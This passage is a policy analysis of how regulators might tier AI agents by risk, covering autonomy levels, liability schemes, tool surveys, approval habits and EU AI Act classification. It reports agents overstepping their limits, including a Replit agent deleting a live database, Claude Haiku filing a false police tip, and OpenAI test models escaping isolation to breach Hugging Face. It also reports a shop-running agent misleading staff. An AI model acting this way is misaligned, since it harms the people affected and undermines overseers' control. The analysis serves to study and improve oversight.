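To show that the levels do not depend on tools, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five. At every level it has the same model, can browse the web and run code, and receives the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. A functional test of whether it can run code would therefore give the same result at each level. At L1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L3 it does most of the work but asks the user which literature to pursue. At L5 it delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

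An agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unattended in the background. Autonomy levels are therefore a poor measure of how much damage an agent can do, and a regulator that used them alone would supervise this agent more closely than a powerful one that often consults its user.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's maximum level. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below the stated level, and the certifier would run its own private tests. A new tool or operating environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. This accounts for agents whose permissions change in an afternoon, but their developers would have to renew certificates often.

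They propose testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and is rated L5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice in the one after, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needed to pass. Showing that an agent is L1 would take five rounds, unless the tester starts with a good guess of its level.

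This procedure mixes autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. An agent built to run alone but bad at its job would fail the first round. If it then reached the pass mark with help, it would get a lower level, even though nobody would help it in ordinary use. The level would also depend on the tasks and the pass mark.

An inspector can see whether an agent has an off switch or an approval screen, but it is harder to establish whether the user acts as a consultant or approver. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop users from approving everything without thought. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which people using agents were unsure about their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A level that describes the user's intended role may therefore overstate the supervision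 an agent gets. Feng and colleagues propose the certificates and the evaluation but report no trial of either.

### Levels that shift liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, uses five levels of autonomy to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. The paper, by Soder, Smakman and colleagues, borrows the idea from British law on automated vehicles, which moves liability away from the person in the car when the car is driving itself.

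A court or regulator would place an agent at a level by considering how general its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how open its access to outside tools is. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user remains largely liable. At level 5, it acts with minimal human intervention, and developers bear more of the liability. Interface suggests that level 5 agents may justify strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even after taking reasonable care. For level 4 agents, this would depend on safeguards such as sign-off for transactions.

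The point at which liability shifts is less clear. In the summary, liability begins to move toward developers at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text it stays with users through level 3, so it is uncertain whether developers of level 3 agents would bear any.

This vagueness is less of a problem in a liability case than it would be in a licensing system. A court examines one agent after the harm and can use logs and witnesses to judge who had control at the time, whereas a provider that has to pick a tier before launch has no such evidence. Tool access is the easiest input to check from outside, while the generality of the tasks and the user's real control require judgment. Interface names making the levels measurable as a key challenge. It reports no test of them, and the abstract of an earlier workshop paper, *Levels of Autonomy*, describes the taxonomy as "preliminary".

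Interface expects the levels to encourage developers to add approval steps and other controls, since a lower level would mean less liability. It also warns that users who expect to escape liability at level 5 may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so it proposes that users keep some duty of care at every level.

### Twelve scores and one tier

Of these schemes, only Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, produce oversight tiers directly. Their framework is for agents that organizations build for internal use. An assessor follows these steps:

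1. Record what the agent is, and tick which of six properties of agency it has, such as pursuing a goal. The answers do not affect the tier.
2. Choose one of the five levels of Feng and colleagues.
3. Score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions: autonomy, scope of decisions, links between successive actions, authority to act, reach into other systems, scale of potential harm, memory, reversibility, control over other agents, data sensitivity, risk from combining data, and ways for data to leave.
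4. Average the scores that apply, and note the highest.
5. Assign Tier 3 if any score is 3 or the agent is at L5. Assign Tier 2 if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Assign Tier 1 if every score is 1. Levels L3 and L4 push a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

Tier 1 includes documentation and activity logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 may require outside validation, reports to regulators and board approval.

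Liu and colleagues say that the average score separates low from medium risk, but the average can never change the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2, so the tier depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level.

Liu and colleagues chose this design so that many low scores could not offset one high score. In their example, a decision support system with an average score of 1.42 goes into Tier 3 because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. The drawback is that the method puts too many agents in the higher tiers. If all twelve dimensions apply, 531,441 combinations of scores are possible, but only one leads to Tier 1 and at most 4,095 lead to Tier 2. Real agents are not spread evenly across these combinations, but none of the seven typical agents they score reaches Tier 1, not even a tool that only suggests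 code to a programmer. They acknowledge that critics may find the method too restrictive, and reply that early warnings help products last.

Relying on the highest score also means that a single scoring mistake can put an agent in the top tier. If an assessor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

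Scoring errors can also put an agent in too low a tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and their rubric assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet they score their typical transaction agent 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems, and place it in Tier 2. A score of 3 would have put it in Tier 3. If the framework's designers can depart this far from its wording, a firm that wants a lighter tier could probably do the same.

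Memory, control over other agents and reach into other systems are fairly easy to check from an agent's configuration, but reversibility, the scope of the agent's decisions and the scale of potential harm require judgment. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that assessors may interpret the rubric differently. They do not report comparing different assessors' scores or checking the scores against actual harm.

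### The five sample agents under four schemes

The descriptions of the sample agents do not include how closely anyone supervises them, so the table is based on the assumptions that A and E ask for help or approval only when they are stuck or about to do something they treat as consequential, that B runs alone, that a nurse consults C and makes every decision, and that D asks its user which leads to follow. The Singapore register does not produce tiers, so its column shows the main abilities it would record.

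| Agent | Abilities in the Singapore register | Rule of Two | Autonomy level | TrustX tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shopping agent with a $50 limit | Business transactions, internet access | Has all three; needs approval | L4 | 3 |
| B: coding agent confined to an isolated test environment | Running code, managing files | Passes | L5 | 3 |
| C: read-only agent that advises on emergency patient triage | Conversation, reading data | Passes | L1 | 3 |
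| D: research agent that can browse and submit web forms | Internet access, computer use | Passes unless its browser can reach private accounts | L3 | 3 |
| E: coding agent with write access to a live database | Running code, managing data | Passes if it reads only trusted material | L4 | 3 |

The Rule of Two restricts A and may allow E, which looks backwards if the concern is how much damage a mistake could do. A reads shop pages that anyone might have written, holds a customer's payment details and can send information out, so an attacker could use a shop page to steal those details. The $50 limit caps the money at risk in a purchase but not the loss of private data. E may not give an attacker such an opening, and the rule does not cover what E could destroy by itself.

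Neither the Rule of Two nor SB 1106 requires anyone to decide whether D's web forms count as purchases. Meta's own browsing assistant passes the Rule of Two because its browser starts without any saved logins. D would pass if its browser did the same, which an inspector can check.

B ranks highest on the autonomy levels and C ranks lowest. B runs without supervision where it can do little harm, and Feng and colleagues think L5 may be justified in such cases. C leaves every decision to the nurse, so its level does not reflect the harm from bad advice. The Singapore register handles C better because it includes unqualified medical advice as a risk and considers the field of use. However, one of its recommended controls is to decline requests for specialist advice, which would stop C from doing its job.

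B and E have nearly the same abilities in the register, and only the impact ratings separate them. Khoo and colleagues gave accidental database deletion a 3 for impact in their coding example because the app was used only in a test setting. Deleting a live database would presumably score higher.

TrustX puts all five agents in the top tier, for different reasons. A and D use other organizations' systems, B acts without asking for approval, C handles patient records, and E could cause irreversible damage. B would drop to Tier 2 if it asked for approval and had no other score of 3. This result would be almost no help to a regulator with limited staff in deciding which agent to inspect first.

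One response is to keep supervision and potential damage on separate scales. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the levels of Feng and colleagues and adds five levels for what an agent can do. It treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tool and how hard the action is to undo in practice, not on who approved it. If E deletes the customer records, they are equally hard to recover whether or not a tired engineer approved the request.

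## What simple functional tests would catch: 177,000 agent tools and three incidents

None of these schemes came with a count of the real agents in each of its categories. The closest substitute is a study of tools, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which examined 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools. Stein works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Part of the project was a trial with Britain's financial authorities, who want to understand how agents may change payments.

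### Collecting and sorting the tools

Under MCP, a developer packages tools in a small program called a server, and any agent that supports the protocol can use them. Stein searched GitHub for projects that call themselves MCP servers, added entries from a public directory called Smithery, and got 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and pages that were not servers left 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with about nine tools each. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked that each entry was a real server and copied out the tools from its description.

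The same model then put each tool in one of three classes. Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web or querying a database. Reasoning tools analyze data, as a calculator or planning aid does. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Checking whether a tool is an action tool is almost the same as applying the functional test "can change something outside itself".

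Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning also each labeled a sample of 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81 percent of the time. This is the closest anyone has come to running Diver's experiment on a test for agents, and the level of agreement was only fair. Some of the disagreements were presumably about whether a tool reads or reasons, which would not affect a yes-or-no test of action. Still, a regulator should expect disputes about a noticeable minority of tools, even when experts apply the test.

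### From tools to agents

| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

A test of whether a tool can change something outside itself would catch about 64,000 of the published tools, or a little over a third. Those tools accounted for 65 percent of downloads in February 2026, up from 27 percent in November 2024. Among tools from registered companies, their share of downloads rose from 21 to 71 percent. Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

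Regulators would be sorting agents, though, and an agent meets the test if any of its tools does. Stein found at least one action tool on 11,174 servers, or 58 percent. An agent that used three servers picked at random would have about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one action tool. Developers do not pick at random, so this is only an illustration, but the test would probably catch most agents that have more than a handful of tools. It is a reasonable way to tell an agent from a chatbot, but it is far too broad for choosing which agents need months of testing.

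Stein estimates the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation and using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. In high-stakes fields, the tools usually handle less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorize prescriptions. However, occupation is a crude guide to the stakes, since a systems administrator's tool may be able to erase a company's files.

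The test would also miss the half of published tools that only read. Agent C, the triage adviser, needs nothing else.

### Payments and code

A test limited to payments would catch far less. Stein counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 8 percent of all servers. The text describes them as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to any payment tools, so the count may include some that only show invoices or create payment links. The count grew about 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same months, so payment tools have spread roughly as fast as tools in general. Finance does have more action tools than Stein's pattern for other high-stakes occupations would predict.

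The number of tools that a test for running code would catch is harder to estimate. About 67 percent of the published tools are for software development and other IT work, but many of them only look up documentation or read a project's files. Tools that run code are a subclass of the action tools, so they make up at most 36 percent of the total. The subclass also includes file operations, so a regulator who used it would have to decide whether saving a document counts as running code.

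Browsers are a bigger problem for both tests. Stein calls a tool general-purpose if it works in an open environment, such as the whole web or a user's desktop. These tools make up 14 percent of those published but 45 percent of downloads. A browser lets an agent shop online without a payment tool, so the doubt about Agent D would come up often. Stein notes that a browser tool lacks the clear risk profile of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency. As agents shift from specialized tools to browsers, a list of named abilities will become less useful for telling them apart.

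### Private tools and missing context

Stein treats the figures as a lower bound, because companies also build private tools that never appear on GitHub. The downloads also exclude the ready-made connectors that chatbot companies build into their products. The missing tools may well differ from the public ones, and tools for running a bank or a power station are especially likely to be private.

The download shares are weaker evidence than the counts. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, which show installations but not whether anyone used the servers. Each download counts toward every tool on the server, so installing a server only to read files also raises the figures for its editing tools. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers account for 79 percent of downloads. If the model misclassified the tools on one of these servers, the overall shares could change by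 several percentage points.

A published tool also shows only what an agent might do. The same database tool, with the same GitHub description, can connect to a throwaway copy or to a hospital's live records. Stein read each description once, so tools that developers added later are missing. This gap may become more serious as agents write more of their own tools. Among servers created in February 2026, 62 percent showed signs of AI-assisted programming, and Stein expects public listings to lose their value if agents start building tools whenever they need them.

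### What developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied finished agents, choosing 30 prominent general-purpose ones from 95 candidates. They recorded 45 facts about each from public documents and any corrections that developers sent, but did not test the agents.

To qualify, an agent had to have write access to a computer and be able to make at least three tool calls by itself. All 30 can therefore change something outside themselves, so a test of that ability would put them in the same tier. Yet they differ greatly in when they ask for permission. Some command-line coding agents ask before editing files or running commands, and some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments. Once Perplexity's Comet browser has a request, it proceeds without asking. HubSpot's business agents ask for approval by default, but a customer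 can set one up to start when a record changes and run without approval.

Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, so their users can add tools after release, including many in Stein's collection. The provider therefore may not know what a particular customer's agent can do.

Outsiders can usually find out whether an agent runs code, but often not how well its developer contains it. Staufer and colleagues compiled eight safety entries for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. They found documented isolation for only nine agents, and no documented way to stop four of the 30. Some of these safeguards may exist without being publicly described. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments. An official applying an open standard without legal power to demand the missing facts would have little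 to go on beyond an agent's visible abilities.

Factual questions produced consistent answers. A second person reviewed every entry and found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. This level of agreement probably overstates how well two regulators would agree, because the team had practiced together and refined its instructions as it worked.

### How often people approve without looking

A company that runs the model can see more. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, along with sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

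Anthropic reports elsewhere that users accept 93 percent of the prompts that do appear. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that many experienced users are watching. The programmer Simon Willison argues that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. Anthropic also advises against requiring approval of every action, although it has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule.

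This setting matters for a tiering test because the user controls it. If a law put agents with human approval in a lighter tier, Claude Code would qualify with its default settings, but a large share of its experienced users' sessions would have no approvals, even if nobody tried to game the test.

Among the customers' agents, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude labeled the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a test based on whether an agent acts at all would mostly catch actions that someone can undo. But if each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Real agents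 vary more than this, and many never do anything irreversible.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk of about a million calls from 1 to 10. Claude used general judgment rather than fixed criteria, so it was in effect applying an open standard. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while calls that autonomously traded cryptocurrency averaged 2.2. A test of buying and selling would have caught the trades and missed the medical records. The comparison is shaky, since Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Although it runs the model, Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate calls to one agent's session or see whether a customer's staff check the results afterwards, which an official would want to know.

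### An agent that deleted a database

Known incidents are another way to compare the approaches. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a software company's live database. The functional test "buys things or runs code" would have caught this agent, and so would the broader test of whether an agent changes anything outside itself. Stein attributes such accidents to agents having tools that can take irreversible actions, including running code and modifying databases.

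The result of a holistic assessment would have depended on what the assessor examined. Someone who examined this company's setup would have seen an agent with write access to live records, like Agent E, and would very likely have rated it high-risk. But someone who examined Replit's product before release would have seen a general tool for building software, with risks that depend on what each customer connects to it, and could understandably have rated it medium-risk.

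### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

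The test "buys things or runs code" would probably have missed this agent, because the public accounts describe it as filling in a form, without buying anything or running code. If it worked through a browser, the result is arguable, as with Agent D. The broader test would have caught it, because submitting a form sends information to someone else. California's list of abilities would also have covered it, since the list includes using external tools. The Rule of Two would have let it through unless the session also had access to private data.

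An assessor would probably have rated it as low-risk as well, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and practicing on web pages sounds harmless. Submitting a false police tip takes hardly any capability, though people who worry about AI risk tend to look first at the most capable models. The task itself was the warning sign, because some randomly selected pages will belong to police forces, courts or hospitals. An assessor who started from the model's size would most likely not have asked what the agent would do on such a page, but asking could have revealed the problem and led them to require the agent to stop before submitting anything.

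Whether missing this agent counts as under-inclusion depends on the duties the tier imposes. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this kind of incident had minimal real-world impact. One tip with a spam label would hardly justify months of testing, but it is a good case for lighter duties, such as keeping logs and promptly telling anyone the agent has affected.

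### The Hugging Face intrusion

Also in July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks and had turned down some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to the prototype.

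The agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agent tampered with public models or datasets.

On paper, the agent worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access and could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. The test "buys things or runs code" would still have caught it, because it ran code. A test of whether an agent changes anything outside itself might have missed it if officials had relied on its permissions. The exemption for isolated environments that would have exempted Agent B would also have exempted this agent, even though its isolation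 failed.

An assessor who knew the purpose of the test would have had good reason to rate the agent as high-risk, because it combined very capable models, weakened safeguards and instructions to carry out attacks. The main argument for a lower rating was the isolation, which OpenAI considered strong, but it is hard to say how much an assessor would have relied on it. An outside official might not have known about the test at all, because the prototype was never meant for release.

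### The three incidents compared

The last column of the table is a reconstruction from facts that were available before each incident.

| Agent | Buys things or runs code? | Can change something outside itself? | Likely holistic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | Yes | Yes | High for this customer's setup; perhaps medium for the product |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on random web pages | Probably not | Yes | Low, unless the assessor thought about the pages |
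| OpenAI's models in a cyberattack test | Yes | Not according to its permissions | High, unless the assessor trusted the isolation |

The police tip and the Hugging Face intrusion both happened during a developer's own work, before any customer was involved. If a tier's duties began only when a product went on sale, they would not have applied to either agent, whichever test the law used.

These three cases cannot show how often either approach fails. They were selected because something went wrong and the public heard about it, and they include no harmless agents, so they provide no information about over-inclusion. Even if they were a random sample of dangerous agents, catching two out of three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge how risky an agent looked beforehand, which weakens the holistic ratings.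 A fairer trial would mix descriptions of these three agents with several dozen harmless ones and give them to assessors who had never heard of the incidents.

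## The EU AI Act: classifying agents by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, would probably not have put any of these three agents in its high-risk tier, the strictest for AI systems it does not ban. The Act assigns systems to this tier mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and marketing. Writing software, filling in web forms and testing cyberattacks are not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes.

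The Act does not define agents or treat them as a separate category. The European Commission's guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". The Act regulates the models inside agents separately, partly through a threshold for the computing power used to train them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can contribute to extra duties for its provider, but neither makes an agent high-risk.

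Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one finished standard for high-risk systems.

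### The route to high-risk status

The most detailed account of the classification rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. A provider following the draft would go through these steps:

1. Confirm that the product is an AI system. Nearly every agent is.
2. Check the product route in Article 6(1). A system is high-risk if it is a product under certain EU safety laws, which Annex I lists, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.
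3. Check the list of uses in Annex III, which Article 6(2) makes high-risk. The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only specific uses within each area count, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness.
4. See whether a listed system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). One of four conditions is enough. The system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that are high-risk under the product route cannot use these exemptions.
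5. Check for profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A listed system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions.

The provider goes through these steps itself before putting the system on the market. If it claims an exemption, it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can review the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties.

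The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks national authorities will probably follow them anyway. The Commission was supposed to issue them by February 2, 2026, according to *AI Act*, a calendar from the law firm Arendt. It has since promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. There was still no sign of one on November 24, when Uuk (2026) summarized the Commission's latest work on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

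### A closed list with judgment at the edges

Annex III is a closed list that only the Commission can add uses to, by a formal act and under conditions the Act sets. The Commission must review the list every year. Lawmakers therefore settled most of the content in advance, as with a rule in Kaplow's sense. But the list names uses rather than abilities, and it often takes judgment to decide whether a system has a listed use or does little enough to be exempt.

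The exemptions depend on how much a system influences a decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system sorts visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. This is a narrow procedural task, so the system can be exempt. If it also labeled documents "useful" or "less useful", it would shape the official's assessment and lose the exemption. Similarly, reminding an official which laws apply to a benefits claim is preparatory work, but recommending a result for a particular claimant is not.

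Some of the distinctions are very fine. The European Commission gives two examples of systems that listen to emergency calls and pick out keywords for the person answering. One helps to classify the call by severity and is high-risk, while the other transcribes unclear calls and highlights relevant words, and falls outside the listed use. A call-taker who sees "not breathing" highlighted may not notice much difference between them. Diver's fifty reviewers might well disagree about how to classify the two systems if they hadn't seen the Commission's answers.

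Under the draft, a listed system is exempt if it meets one of the four conditions and does not profile people, even if some risk remains, so an official who reviews an exemption does not judge the system's overall risk. An exemption can remove an individual listed system that does very little from the tier, but an official cannot add an unlisted agent that looks dangerous. The Commission would have to amend the list first.

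### Why payments and code are not enough

Buying things or running code does not by itself make an agent high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows this by mapping nine kinds of agent to the EU laws that their actions trigger. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants' CVs is high-risk, but a coding agent that runs tests and deploys software is not, nor is a customer-service agent that pays refunds or an accounting agent that arranges invoice payments. The accounting agent would become high-risk if its provider also intended it to assess people's creditworthiness, even if its access to the bank account stayed the same.

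A functional test for payments or code would give almost the opposite results. It would cover the coding and accounting agents but miss the recruitment agent, which needs only a database of applicants, a calendar and email. The Act puts recruitment on the list because a biased ranking can cost people jobs, and that harm does not depend on the agent's tools.

An agent's abilities matter more once it is in the tier. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft cybersecurity standard treats open-ended code execution as a risk, so a provider may have to restrict it. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The inventory resembles the declaration of abilities in the Singapore framework, but here it only helps the provider find out which laws apply. They also conclude that high-risk agents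 whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### Foreseeable uses and foreseeable misuse

Intended purpose is easy to identify for a program that only ranks job applicants, but much harder for a general-purpose agent, whose provider may not have any particular use in mind. Under the draft, if the instructions, contracts and marketing present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. This applies in particular where the system is capable of those uses and customer demand for them is reasonably foreseeable.

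The Act also has a concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. If the provider's description comes first and foreseeability second, this definition is consistent with the other provision, under which foreseeable uses seem to count towards the intended purpose.

Suppose a firm sells an agent "for all your office work". Some customers will predictably use it to rank job applicants. The firm has not excluded this use, so it is part of the intended purpose and the agent is high-risk. A second firm sells an identical agent for bookkeeping only, and its website, manual and contracts all exclude recruitment. Some of its customers will just as predictably rank applicants with it, but this is misuse outside the intended purpose and does not make the agent high-risk.

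Foreseeability can therefore help fill in a broad description but cannot override a narrow one that the provider uses consistently. This is close to a rebuttable presumption that a broadly described agent capable of a listed use is high-risk unless the provider's own materials show otherwise.

### Excluding the listed uses on paper

This gives providers an obvious way to game the test. A firm could advertise an agent for almost anything and forbid every Annex III use in its terms of service, which few customers read. Under the draft, however, a disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the marketing in effect promotes the excluded uses, for instance through its examples. Any limits must also be clear, concrete and coherent in all the materials.

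The table applies this to four versions of the office agent. All four have the same model, tools and permissions, and all can rank job applicants.

| Provider's materials | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Advertised for all office work, with no exclusions | High-risk |
| Advertised with a demonstration of ranking applicants, which the terms forbid | High-risk |
| Advertised for all office work, with recruitment forbidden only in the terms | Probably high-risk, because the limit is missing from the other materials |
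| Advertised for bookkeeping, with recruitment clearly excluded everywhere | Not high-risk |

The draft largely prevents providers from selling an agent to recruiters while denying that it is for recruitment, which would be the most profitable way to avoid the tier. A provider that wants to avoid the tier has to stop advertising the agent for recruitment, and may lose customers who want a recruitment tool. Officials can check most of this with little effort by comparing brochures, manuals and contracts, without access to the agent. A provider's "statements" also count, but spoken promises by sales staff are harder to check.

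The fourth version is still a problem because the draft's general principles do not require a provider to block an excluded use or look for customers who ignore the exclusion. A firm could also advertise an agent for all office work "except the uses listed in Annex III" and print the same notice on every page. The exclusion would then be consistent, and the agent's classification as high-risk would depend on an official's view of what the rest of the advertising promotes. If customers ignored the notice, the provider would have reached a lighter tier without lowering the risk.

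This kind of gaming may also be hard to notice. A provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption has to register the system, so officials know where to look. A provider whose materials exclude every listed use can conclude that the agent was never on the list, in which case this duty does not apply. Providers that want to avoid attention therefore have a reason to rely on exclusions instead of exemptions.

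The exclusion may still affect who is responsible. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can take on the provider's duties. A dental practice that used the bookkeeping agent to choose a new receptionist might have to carry out the risk management and conformity assessment that the software firm avoided. It would hardly be able to do so, because it did not build the agent and may know little about how it works. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when using an agent against its terms counts as changing its purpose.

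### Human approval and linked agents

Adding a human approver does not take an agent out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission says "the only relevant determinant" under Annex III is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and a person who confirms the agent's choices does not change that purpose. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so promising it should not exempt them. A person's role can matter only as evidence for one of the exemptions, for example if it shows that the agent merely prepares files for someone else to assess.

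The Act is therefore harder to evade with a confirmation button, which could have defeated the July text of SB 1106. An agent's classification also does not change when users turn approvals off, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. The drawback is that real supervision does not lower an agent's tier. A recruitment agent is in the same tier whether an expert carefully reviews every ranking or nobody checks any.

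A provider also cannot avoid the tier by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent collects job applications, a second scores them and a third writes the shortlist. The first might count as a narrow procedural tool if a firm sold it separately. The draft treats the three as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly applies this rule to agents that work through linked actions. The rule avoids the circular wording of SB 1106.

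The draft is unclear on two points. One paragraph keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are separable and do not feed into the decision, but another, read literally, denies it to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", regardless of what it contributes. The paragraphs on combined systems also do not specify who counts as the provider when a customer connects agents from three different firms. The customer seems most likely, because nobody else chose the combination.

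### Disagreement among legal scholars

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act relies on assumptions that do not hold for agents. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each firm involved has a distinct role. But agents can adapt as they work and use outside tools, and several firms may share responsibility for one agent.

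Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked and misled company staff. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a game console and ordered live fish. The Act does not list running a shop as a high-risk use, so the agent would not be high-risk even though it bought goods, set prices and was easy to exploit. That seems right for a vending machine, since Gardhouse and colleagues call the losses trivial. But an agent with the same faults and a budget of several million dollars would not be high-risk either.

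The criticism about changing risks is more convincing when applied to the Act's duties than to how it classifies agents. An agent's purpose usually stays the same even though its tools may change in an afternoon. An agent for ordering office supplies still has that purpose after someone connects it to a new payment service, so its provider doesn't have to reclassify it. This makes the test easier to administer than one based on abilities, but it also means the classification stays the same when a new connection makes the agent far more dangerous.

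Gardhouse and colleagues also find that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse, whereas the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions. This is partly because the Act classifies agents by intended purpose, and providers hardly ever intend criminal use. They add that the Act leaves much to providers' discretion, divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and requires technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. These problems are serious for a test that providers apply to themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that policymakers will soon have to change their approach.

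Classifying more agents as high-risk would not solve everything, because some of the duties for high-risk systems may fit agents badly. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* points out that the Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent that places orders may have done something irreversible by the time it is stopped, and may have no safe state to return to.

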